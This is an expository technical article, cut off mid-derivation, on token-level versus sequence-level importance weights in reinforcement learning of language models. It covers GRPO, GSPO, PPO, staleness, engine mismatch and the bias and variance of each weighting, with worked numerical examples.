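# Token-Level and Sequence-Level Importance Weights in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

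## How a language model learns from responses written by an older copy

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model being trained is seldom identical to the copy that wrote the responses, because it has usually changed a little since then and often runs on different software. Importance weights are the standard correction for this difference. An importance weight is the probability of a piece of text under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the copy that wrote it. The piece of text can be a single token (a word or a fragment of a word), everything up to that token, or the whole response. Researchers disagree about which to use, and the choice matters because the weight sets how strongly each part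 of a response changes the model.

### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, depending on the situation. A language model is such a rule. The situation is the prefix, meaning the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the process formally: each new token joins the prefix, the model draws another, and so on until it draws the token that ends the response. The probability of a response $y$ with $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

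$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t\le T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. Training algorithms work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token.

The reward usually comes once, for the whole response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company DeepSeek used simple rules to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. For a mathematics problem, a program checked the final answer, which the model had to give in a fixed format. For a programming problem, the program ran the model's code against test cases. A separate reward of equal weight covered formatting. No rule scored individual steps of the reasoning. With only these rewards, accuracy on the 2024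 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In Han and Hu's formal version, the reward is zero for every token except the last, which is assigned the entire reward.

### REINFORCE and the advantage

The simplest way to turn such a reward into a change in the model is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Han and Hu credit to a 1992 paper by Williams. Its goal is the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average score over all the responses that the model might write. The gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected reward fastest, is

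$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t\le T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The algorithm samples a response, obtains its reward $R$, and computes for each token the parameter change that would make that token more probable after its prefix. It multiplies each change by $R$ and takes a small step along their sum. If a token had probability 0.2, the step raises its raw score, from which the software computes the probability, by an amount proportional to 0.8, and lowers the scores of the competing tokens in proportion to their own probabilities. Since all prefixes share one set of parameters, the step also changes probabilities after prefixes that do not appear in the response.

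If rewards are 0 or 1, this rule makes correct responses more probable, while incorrect ones have no direct effect. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage, in place of the reward. A response's tokens become more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the gradient. It leaves the average gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the response, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own responses.

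Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. The earlier algorithm PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, needed a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well each prefix would turn out. GRPO drops that network. It samples $G$ responses, scores them, and computes

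$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

with the standard deviation in the denominator. Every token of response $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$. Take five attempts at a hard problem, of which one succeeds:

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group average (0.2) | Advantage (divided by 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0 each | −0.2 each | −0.5 each |

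Training strongly raises the probability of the single success and weakly lowers the probability of each failure. On an easy problem with four successes out of five, each success gets 0.5 and the lone failure gets −2. If all five succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

The group average includes the response's own reward, so it is not independent of the response. Han and Hu show that, without division by the standard deviation, this dependence only scales the update by a constant $(G-1)/G$, or 0.8 in a group of five. This is equivalent to taking a smaller training step.

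### Why the training data are rarely fresh

The REINFORCE formula averages over responses from the current policy, which is the model at the moment of the update. Each update changes the policy, so responses sampled earlier no longer strictly meet this requirement. DeepSeekMath met it by sampling 64 responses per question and making a single update after each round of sampling. Writing responses is the slow part of training, so most later systems learn from responses written by a copy of the model that differs to some degree from the current policy. This copy is called the behaviour policy.

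One cause is that trainers generate responses in large batches, which is the most efficient use of hardware, then split each batch into mini-batches and update the model on each in turn. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this standard practice in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* and use four mini-batches per batch in their experiments. In DeepSeek-R1's training, each round of generation produced 8,192 responses, which the trainer split at random into 16 mini-batches of 512. By the last mini-batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it wrote the responses. The difference these updates create between the current model and the copy that wrote the responses is called staleness.

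Generating responses in parallel with training makes them more stale. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (March 2026) compared 16 open-source libraries for this kind of training. It reports that a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 3.7 hours on one H100 processor, or about 28 minutes on eight, to write 512 responses of 32,000 tokens each. If training has to wait for the responses, its processors sit idle, and one slow response can delay a whole group because the group average needs every reward. The libraries built for parallel work therefore run generation and training on separate processors, store finished responses until training uses them, and regularly send new parameters to the generators.

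How stale the data become depends on the settings. In the simplest parallel arrangement, responses fall at most one training step behind, while the library open-instruct uses a limit of eight steps in production. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compares updating the generator's parameters after every step with updating them after every eight, on batches of 4,096 responses. A response can also age while the model is still writing it, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this ageing from the time a finished response spends waiting. Longer responses age more during generation and tend to come from harder problems, so a trainer that discards the stalest data may discard the hardest problems too. Some systems update the generator's parameters partway through a response. The behaviour policy then consists of several versions of the model, but the trainer can still use the probability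 that the generator recorded for each token.

Two different programs run the model during reinforcement learning. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang generate text quickly, and training engines such as FSDP and Megatron compute gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two kinds of engine can assign clearly different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters have not changed, a problem called engine mismatch. In extreme cases, one engine gave a token a probability of 1 and the other gave it a probability of 0.

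*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to different implementations of the same operations and to the order of additions. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can change with the number of requests an engine handles together. In one sentence written by the open model Qwen3-8B, most tokens had nearly identical probabilities in both engines. But after "The problem states", the generating engine ranked "that" first, while the training engine ranked a colon and a line break first, with a probability of about 0.56. In training runs with a smaller model, the average gap was small, but the largest gap in log-probability was close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

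### Importance sampling

Statisticians have a general method for learning about one distribution from samples of another. To find the average of a quantity $f$ under a target distribution $p$, given samples from $q$, one multiplies each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[f(z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,f(z)\Big].$$

Suppose a game pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and we want to know its average payout with a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but we only have a fair coin to toss. Each head from the fair coin gets the weight $0.6/0.5=1.2$, since heads are more common with the bent coin, and each tail gets $0.4/0.5=0.8$. On average, half of the tosses are heads and pay 1.2 after weighting, and the other half pay nothing, so the weighted average is 0.6, which is the bent coin's average payout.

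The method works only if $q$ gives some probability to everything that $p$ can produce. Tosses of a coin with two tails can't be used to estimate how often another coin lands heads, whatever the weights. *Stale but Stable* therefore samples from the model's full vocabulary, without the common practice of excluding improbable tokens. The equation also holds only on average. Seven heads in ten tosses of the fair coin, for example, would give an estimate of 0.84.

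### Four weights

In a language model the current policy $\pi_\theta$ plays the part of the bent coin and the behaviour policy, written $\mu$, that of the fair one. The basic ratio is the token weight,

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

It contains both causes of difference. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split it with the help of $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the older copy as the training engine computes it:

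$$w_t=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

Suppose the generating engine gave a token probability 0.40, the training engine gives it 0.44 with the same parameters, and after a few updates the training engine gives it 0.55. The mismatch factor is 0.44/0.40 = 1.1, the staleness factor is 0.55/0.44 = 1.25, and the token weight is their product, 1.375. Both factors can grow in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a small difference can change which ones. Many training programs recompute the old probabilities in the training engine and divide by those, so their ratio measures only staleness. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement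 Learning* (2026) keeps both factors but treats them separately.

The other importance weights all combine token weights. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The last column of the table gives their values for three tosses of the fair coin that came up heads, tails, heads, with the bent coin as the target.

| Weight | Formula | Typical use | Heads, tails, heads |
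|---|---|---|---|
| Token | $w_t$ | PPO and GRPO | 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 |
| Prefix | $\prod_{k=1}^{t}w_k$ | CTPO, a 2026 algorithm | 1.2, 0.96, 1.152 |
| Full sequence | $\prod_{k=1}^{T}w_k$ | REINFORCE with whole-response correction | 1.152 for all three |
| Length-normalised sequence | $\big(\prod_{k=1}^{T}w_k\big)^{1/T}$ | GSPO | about 1.048 for all three |

The token weight compares the two policies on one token and takes the prefix as given. The prefix weight compares them on everything up to and including that token. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) also derive it in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*. The full sequence weight compares the policies on the entire response, so even the first token's weight includes a factor for the text after it. The length-normalised weight is the geometric mean of the token weights. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), the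 algorithm of Zheng, Liu and colleagues, uses it to reduce the noise of the full product, but it is not an exact importance weight.

These weights enter training through a surrogate objective, a quantity that is easier to estimate than the true expected reward. PPO's, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, fits on one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

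The clip function holds the weight within a distance $\varepsilon$ of 1, for example 0.2, which limits how much an update can gain from moving a token's probability far. GRPO applies the same expression to every token, averages over each response's $T_i$ tokens, and then averages over the group:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big].$$

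DeepSeekMath also subtracts a penalty for drift from a reference model. Its GRPO formula has one ratio per token, while the GRPO formula in DeepSeek-R1 has a ratio of whole-response probabilities, although DeepSeek-R1 discusses clipping in terms of tokens. GSPO replaces $w_{i,t}$ with the length-normalised weight $s_i$ and clips once per response.

Now let the two policies be identical. Every token weight is 1, and so is any product of them and any root of that product: all four weights equal 1. The objectives still have a gradient at this point, because the weights begin to move as soon as $\theta$ does. The token weight changes at the rate $\nabla w_t=w_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, and the length-normalised weight at $s_i$ times the average of the $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ terms over the response. With $w_{i,t}=s_i=1$, the gradient formulas that Zheng and colleagues derive for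 GRPO and GSPO become the same expression:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t\le T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t}).$$

This is REINFORCE with a group baseline and division by length. The essay *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* likewise says that, for REINFORCE itself, treating a response as one large action or as many small ones makes no difference on fresh data, because the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

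The choice of unit matters only once the policies differ, but in long responses a very small difference is enough. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a weight of 1.001, the length-normalised weight is also 1.001, but the prefix weight halfway through is about 1.65 and the full sequence weight is about 2.72. In a run organised like DeepSeek-R1's, ignoring engine mismatch, GRPO and GSPO would make the same update on the first of the 16 mini-batches, and their updates could begin to differ on the second.

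## What each weight corrects and what it leaves wrong

Once the current policy $\pi$ has moved away from the behaviour policy $\mu$, the four weights produce different updates from the same responses. This section compares them with the update REINFORCE would make from responses freshly sampled from $\pi$, which follows the gradient of the expected reward. Only the full sequence weight reproduces that update on average. The token weight and the prefix weight each correct only part of the difference between the policies, and the remaining error can be large enough to reverse an update.

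### Three mismatches

The behaviour policy shapes the evidence for making a token in a stale response more or less probable in three ways. Suppose the token is the 200th in a 500-token solution. The behaviour policy generated the 199 tokens before it, so the current policy may rarely reach that prefix. It also sampled the token from its own probabilities. Finally, it generated the 300 tokens that follow, which largely determined whether the answer was right.

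The essay *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* calls these the state mismatch, the action mismatch and the value mismatch. The value mismatch is the least obvious of the three. The reward for an old response reflects how good a token is when the old model writes the rest of the response. Old rewards therefore understate the token's value if the model has since become better at finishing such solutions, and overstate it if the model has become worse.

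For any position $t$, the full sequence weight splits into three factors that match the three mismatches:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{T}w_k=\underbrace{\prod_{k<t}w_k}_{\text{prefix reached}}\times\underbrace{w_t}_{\text{token chosen}}\times\underbrace{\prod_{k>t}w_k}_{\text{what follows}}.$$

The token weight keeps only the middle factor, while the prefix weight keeps the first two. Each cell in the table shows the policy that the weighted average describes.

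| Weight | Prefix reached | Token chosen | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | behaviour policy | current policy | behaviour policy |
| Prefix | current policy | current policy | behaviour policy |
| Full sequence | current policy | current policy | current policy |
| Length-normalised | behaviour policy, slightly adjusted | behaviour policy, slightly adjusted | behaviour policy, slightly adjusted |

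The length-normalised weight is the $T$-th root of the product of all three factors. In a 500-token response, this divides the logarithm of each factor by 500.

### The full sequence weight and the true gradient

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples is the right value. For the full sequence weight, the proof takes one line. The average over the behaviour policy's responses is a sum over all possible responses, each multiplied by its probability $\mu(y\mid x)$. The weight is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, so $\mu$ cancels:

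$$\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE gradient for the prompt $x$. Han and Hu note that a baseline independent of the response leaves this gradient unchanged, as it does on fresh data.

The essay on the two kinds of sampling explains the same result without algebra. If the whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the only situation in which the model acts. Neither the prompts, which come from a dataset, nor the reward of a finished response changes when the model does. Two of the three mismatches therefore cannot arise, and the sequence-level weight corrects the third. However, this weight is noisy because it is a product of hundreds or thousands of factors.

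### What the token weight optimises instead

Describing the token weight's target requires the value of a token under a given policy. Let $s_t$ be the prefix before position $t$. Let $Q^\mu(s_t,a)$ be the expected reward if token $a$ follows that prefix and the behaviour policy $\mu$ generates the rest. Let $V^\mu(s_t)$ be the expected reward if $\mu$ also generates the next token. The token's true advantage under the behaviour policy is $A^\mu=Q^\mu-V^\mu$. GRPO's group advantage is a crude approximation of $A^\mu$ that uses one number for the entire response.

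Now average the token-weighted term $w_t R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ in stages. Hold the prefix and the token fixed first. The behaviour policy wrote everything after them, so the reward averages to $Q^\mu(s_t,y_t)$. Next, average over the token. The behaviour policy picks it with probability $\mu$, the weight multiplies by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, and the result is as if the current policy had picked it. Nothing in the expression adjusts the probability of the prefix, so prefixes keep the frequencies that the behaviour policy gave them:

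$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w_tR\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q^\mu(s_t,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\big].$$

Summed over positions, this is exactly the gradient of a surrogate objective,

$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi_\theta)=J(\mu)+\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A^\mu(s_t,a)\big].$$

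Replacing $Q^\mu$ with $A^\mu$ does not change the gradient, because $V^\mu(s_t)$ is the same for every candidate token. The token weight is therefore also unbiased, but for $\mathcal L_\mu$ rather than for $J$, the objective that training aims to raise. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses the same kind of target for engine mismatch, correcting the distribution of each token given its prefix but not the distribution of prefixes.

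The surrogate goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted a way to improve a policy without the risk of making it worse. They proved a lemma, now known as the performance-difference lemma, that relates the rewards of any two policies. For text it has a very short proof. Adding a token to a prefix produces the next prefix, so $Q^\mu(s_t,y_t)=V^\mu(s_{t+1})$, and each advantage is simply the change in expected reward that one token brings. Added up over a response, these changes cancel except at the ends, leaving $R-V^\mu(x)$, the actual reward minus what the behaviour policy would have expected from the prompt. Averaging over the current policy's responses gives

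$$J(\pi)=J(\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,y_t)\Big].$$

This equation is exact. The surrogate differs from it in one respect, which is that its prefixes come from $\mu$.

Kakade and Langford showed when that substitution is safe. They formed a new policy that follows a candidate policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. If the candidate's average advantage on the old policy's states is positive, the reward rises in proportion to $\alpha$, with an error of order $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step always helps. At $\alpha=1$, where the candidate replaces the old policy, their guarantee allows a substantial loss, because the candidate may often visit states that the old policy rarely saw and that therefore have little weight in the average.

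Later algorithms kept the surrogate and still needed small steps. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, maximises the surrogate while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO replaced that limit with clipping. Han and Hu describe the surrogate as a linear approximation to the expected reward when the reward is treated as a function of the policy's probabilities. The surrogate's gradient with respect to the model's parameters generally matches the true gradient only where the two policies are the same.

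### Rewards that arrive before the end

The full product is not always necessary. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, studied tasks that pay a reward at every step, and asked how to estimate one policy's expected reward from another policy's experience. Their method, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the ratios up to the moment when it arrives. In the notation used here, with a reward $r_k$ after token $k$,

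$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}r_k\prod_{i\le k}w_i\Big].$$

Precup and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased. The reason is that a token weight averages to 1 under the behaviour policy, whatever the prefix:

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=1.$$

Tokens generated after reward $r_k$ arrives cannot change it, so multiplying $r_k$ by their weights would add noise without changing its average.

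Suppose a coding assistant earns one point for passing a first test after 100 tokens and another for passing a second test after 1,000. The weight for the first point needs only 100 factors instead of 1,000. Precup and colleagues tried their estimators on 100 randomly built problems with random rewards at every step, where this reduction should make a difference.

When the only reward comes at the end of a response, as is usual, $r_1,\dots,r_{T-1}$ are all zero. Only the last term of the sum remains, and its weight is the product of all $T$ ratios, so the per-decision estimator is the same as the full sequence estimator. The same is true of the gradient, because each token must be credited for the final reward, and the probability of that reward depends on every token in between.

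### The prefix weight and the missing factor

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the prefix weight as a per-decision correction that removes the token weight's bias with less noise than the full product. Proposition 1 of their 2026 work on the algorithm CTPO states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t}\Big(\prod_{k\le t}w_k\Big)A_t(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

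The proof uses the principle behind per-decision sampling. The advantage $A_t$ and the gradient of the log-probability depend only on text up to position $t$. The weights of later tokens average to 1, so dropping them does not change the expected gradient.

This is correct if $A_t$ is the true advantage under the current policy, which Lei and colleagues write explicitly as $A^\pi$ in an equivalent theorem published in January 2026. However, the trainer does not have this advantage. Calculating it requires knowing how often the current policy would succeed from each prefix, and the old responses show only how often the behaviour policy succeeded.

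When Zhang and colleagues turn from the theorem to their algorithm, they follow GRPO and give every token an advantage based on the final reward of the old response. That reward depends on the text after position $t$, so the step that dropped the later weights no longer holds. Given the text up to $t$, those weights average to 1 by themselves, but not when they multiply the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\prod_{k>t}w_k\cdot R\,\Big|\,s_t,y_t\Big]=Q^\pi(s_t,y_t),\qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R\,\big|\,s_t,y_t\big]=Q^\mu(s_t,y_t).$$

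When the reward comes only at the end of the sequence, the prefix weight gives a gradient in which the current policy generates the tokens through position $t$ and the behaviour policy generates the rest. This corrects the prefixes and the token but not the value mismatch. Nothing follows the last token, so its prefix weight equals the full weight and the correction is complete. For the first token, the prefix weight equals the token weight because there is no earlier text to correct.

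Lei and colleagues' algorithm, MinPRO, also takes its advantages from the final rewards of a group of old responses. It replaces the product of the earlier tokens' weights with the smallest of those weights. This makes the algorithm more stable but moves it further from the theorem. A second network like PPO's could in principle estimate the current policy's advantage at every prefix, but Zheng and colleagues left such networks out of their December 2025 analysis because they had found them very hard to make reliable.

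There is another route to an exact result, and it uses the behaviour policy's advantage. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, applied prefix weights to the performance-difference lemma:

$$J(\pi)=J(\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\prod_{k\le t}w_k\Big)A^\mu(s_t,y_t)\Big].$$

A prefix contains its own history, so a policy can reach it in only one way. The ratio of the two policies' probabilities of reaching it is therefore exactly the product of the earlier token weights. A robot arm can reach the same position through many different movements, so there the product matches the ratio only on average. The result also covers models that use tools. A tool's output has the same probability under both policies, so its factor cancels and the product includes only the weights of the model's own tokens.

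Siboni's equation has no value mismatch, but its gradient differs from the estimator in Proposition 1. The policy's parameters occur in every factor of the prefix weight, and differentiating all of them gives

$$\nabla_\theta\prod_{k\le t}w_k=\Big(\prod_{k\le t}w_k\Big)\sum_{k\le t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_k).$$

The advantage of a late token thus also changes the probabilities of the tokens before it. Siboni calls this credit routing. It makes up for the missing factor. If the current policy has become better at finishing what an early token started, the late tokens' advantages reflect the improvement, and the extra terms apply those advantages to the early token too.

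### A careful path and a shortcut

A constructed example shows how much these differences can matter. A model answers a question with two tokens. The first selects a careful method or a shortcut, and the second is the answer, which is right or wrong. The behaviour policy and the current policy both choose each method half of the time. The careful method succeeds 40% of the time under the behaviour policy and 70% under the current policy, because training has improved its execution. The shortcut succeeds 50% of the time under both. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no baseline.

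The current policy should clearly choose the careful method more often. To see what each weight does, look at the careful method's raw score, called its logit. Raising this logit by a small amount raises the log-probability of "careful" by half that amount and lowers that of "shortcut" by the same. Each method occurs in half of the responses, so the gradient is

$$0.5\times0.5\times(\text{average weighted reward of careful}-\text{average weighted reward of shortcut}).$$

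The first token has a weight of 1 because both policies give it the same probability. The second has a weight of $0.7/0.4=1.75$ when the careful attempt succeeds and $0.3/0.6=0.5$ when it fails. Every weight on the shortcut is 1.

| Weight applied to the first token | Careful: average weighted reward | Shortcut: average weighted reward | Gradient on the careful logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or prefix | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.025 |
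| Full sequence | 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| Length-normalised | 0.4 × √1.75 ≈ 0.53 | 0.50 | about +0.007 |

The token and prefix weights make the shortcut more probable, although the careful method is now better. The full sequence weight gives the update the right direction and size. On the careful path, the second token's weight is 1.75 when the answer is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, and the token and prefix weights lack this information. The second token's weight looks dispensable because it averages to 1 on that path ($0.4\times1.75+0.6\times0.5=1$).

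The length-normalised weight gives a small gradient with the correct sign here, 0.007, but only because the response is short. This figure leaves out GSPO's further division by length, which would halve it without changing its sign. Adding one more token that both policies write with equal probability lowers the weight of a careful success from $1.75^{1/2}\approx1.32$ to $1.75^{1/3}\approx1.21$, and the gradient becomes about −0.004. As the response grows, the gradient approaches the token weight's −0.025.

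Subtracting a baseline of 0.45, the behaviour policy's average reward, would not correct the token weight. On average, it leaves the token, prefix and full results unchanged, but it raises the length-normalised result to about 0.0125 because that weight does not average to 1. Han and Hu found that truncating, masking or clipping exact weights also makes the result sensitive to a constant shift in the reward.

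The negative figure for the prefix weight assumes that each weight multiplies only its own token's gradient, as in Proposition 1 and MinPRO. If we differentiate CTPO's objective as Zhang and colleagues write it, the gradient also passes through the earlier factors in each weight. The first token then also receives the second position's contribution, so the total before division by length is −0.025 + 0.05 = +0.025. With the behaviour policy's true advantages, as in Siboni's equation, the second position contributes 0.075 and the total is the correct 0.05.

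The example proves that the choice of unit can decide which of two behaviours an update reinforces, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens in real training. The sign flips only if the careful method overtakes the shortcut after the model writes the responses and before the update. A jump from 40% to 70% would be extraordinary within a few updates. A move from 49% to 51% would be enough, but the wrong gradient would then be only −0.0025 and the right one +0.0025, so the error would have little effect. Sampling fresh responses also removes the error, because they reflect the new success rate.

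### How large the error can become

The usual defence of the token weight is that policies stay close during training. Zheng and colleagues made this precise in December 2025. They wrote each token weight as $w_t=1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small, and multiplied out the full sequence weight:

$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j+\cdots\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

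Dropping the products of two or more $\delta$s leaves a sum of token weights, up to a constant. Multiplying that sum by the reward and differentiating gives the token-weighted gradient, so the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the full one. Since $\delta_t$ contains both staleness and engine mismatch, Zheng and colleagues conclude that trainers must keep both small, and they test several ways of doing so in their training runs.

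The approximation is accurate only when the differences $\delta_t$, taken together over the whole response, are small. A 1,000-token response contains 499,500 pairs of tokens. If every token weight is 1.001, as in the earlier example, the pair terms that the approximation omits add up to about 0.5, and it gives 2 instead of 2.72. If every $\delta_t$ is 0.0001, it gives 1.1 instead of 1.105. Both cases are unfavourable because all the differences have the same sign. In practice, positive and negative differences partly cancel, because each $w_t$ averages to 1 under the behaviour policy.

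The approximation is also less accurate for the gradient, which training follows, than for the objective. The exact gradient multiplies token $t$'s term by the product of all the other tokens' weights, which is roughly $1+\sum_{k\ne t}\delta_k$. The token-weighted gradient replaces this product with 1, so its error is first order in $\delta$, while the objective's error is second order.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give a bound in place of an approximation. They measure the difference between the policies at position $t$ by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of next tokens. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be its greatest value over all prefixes of that length. Let $A_{\max}$ be the largest size of the behaviour policy's advantage, and $\bar\kappa$ the average over positions of the greatest KL divergence.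 Then

$$|J(\pi)-\mathcal L_\mu(\pi)|\le2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t\varepsilon_t\Big)^2\le A_{\max}T^2\bar\kappa.$$

The proof starts from the performance-difference lemma. The true objective and the surrogate average the same function over different prefixes, so their gap depends on how much the current policy can gain or lose at each position and on the chance that the two policies have already generated different text by then. The first quantity is at most proportional to $\varepsilon_t$, and the second is at most the sum of the earlier $\varepsilon$s. The bound adds the products of these two quantities over all positions, so it is quadratic in the accumulated divergence. A second version uses average divergences instead of maximum ones and multiplies each by the number of tokens still to come, so early divergences count most.

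With $A_{\max}=1$ and 1,000 tokens, a distance of 0.0001 per token limits the error to 0.02. A distance of 0.001 limits it to 2, which is too loose to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1. Real training is far beyond this range. In one of Hu and colleagues' stable runs, on responses about four updates old, a lower bound on the average KL divergence was about 0.0007 per token. For 1,000 tokens, the right-hand bound is then at least 670 times $A_{\max}$. Hu and colleagues conclude from the right-hand bound that divergence adds up along a response, and that a trainer should therefore accept or reject whole responses. They do not use it as a numerical guarantee.

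The bound also applies to the objective's value, whereas an update depends on its gradient. In the careful-path example, the surrogate's value is exact, but its gradient with respect to the careful logit has the wrong sign. The current policy's expected reward is $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.5=0.60$. The surrogate starts from the behaviour policy's expected reward of 0.45 and adds an advantage of 0.3 on the half of the responses that take the careful path, which also gives $0.45+0.5\times0.3=0.60$.

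Siboni measured a similar gap on a task small enough to calculate every quantity exactly, with a four-token vocabulary, six-token responses, and a reward that depended only on the last token. When the two policies were far apart (an average KL divergence of about 0.33), the token-weighted surrogate estimated the improvement with an average error of at most 0.0003, but the cosine between its gradient and the true gradient was only 0.20 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The full prefix correction had no average error beyond rounding.

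The correction was less useful in training. Siboni fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, to fill in a record with six slots, with a reward for which the right final entry depended on the first. A partial correction, which raises the part of the weight from earlier tokens to the power 0.1, gave an average reward early in training 6.7 percentage points higher than PPO's, with a gain in all 16 paired runs. The exact correction gained 0.1 points. When the reward depended only on the last entry, the partial correction gained 1.9 points but beat PPO in only 8 of the 16 pairs, and the exact correction did worse than PPO in every run. Siboni attributes the exact correction's poor results to the noise from multiplying many weights.

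## Noise in long responses and the length-normalised weight

An unbiased weight gives the right update on average, but each update uses only one batch. If the weights vary widely, a few responses determine most of the update. This problem is extreme for the full sequence weight because its variance grows exponentially with the length of the response.

### How the variance grows

The calculation starts from a single token. A token weight averages to 1 under the behaviour policy, so its variance is the average of its square minus 1:

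$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w_t^2\,\big|\,s_t\big]-1=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid s_t)^2}{\mu(a\mid s_t)}-1=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s_t)-\mu(a\mid s_t)\big)^2}{\mu(a\mid s_t)}.$$

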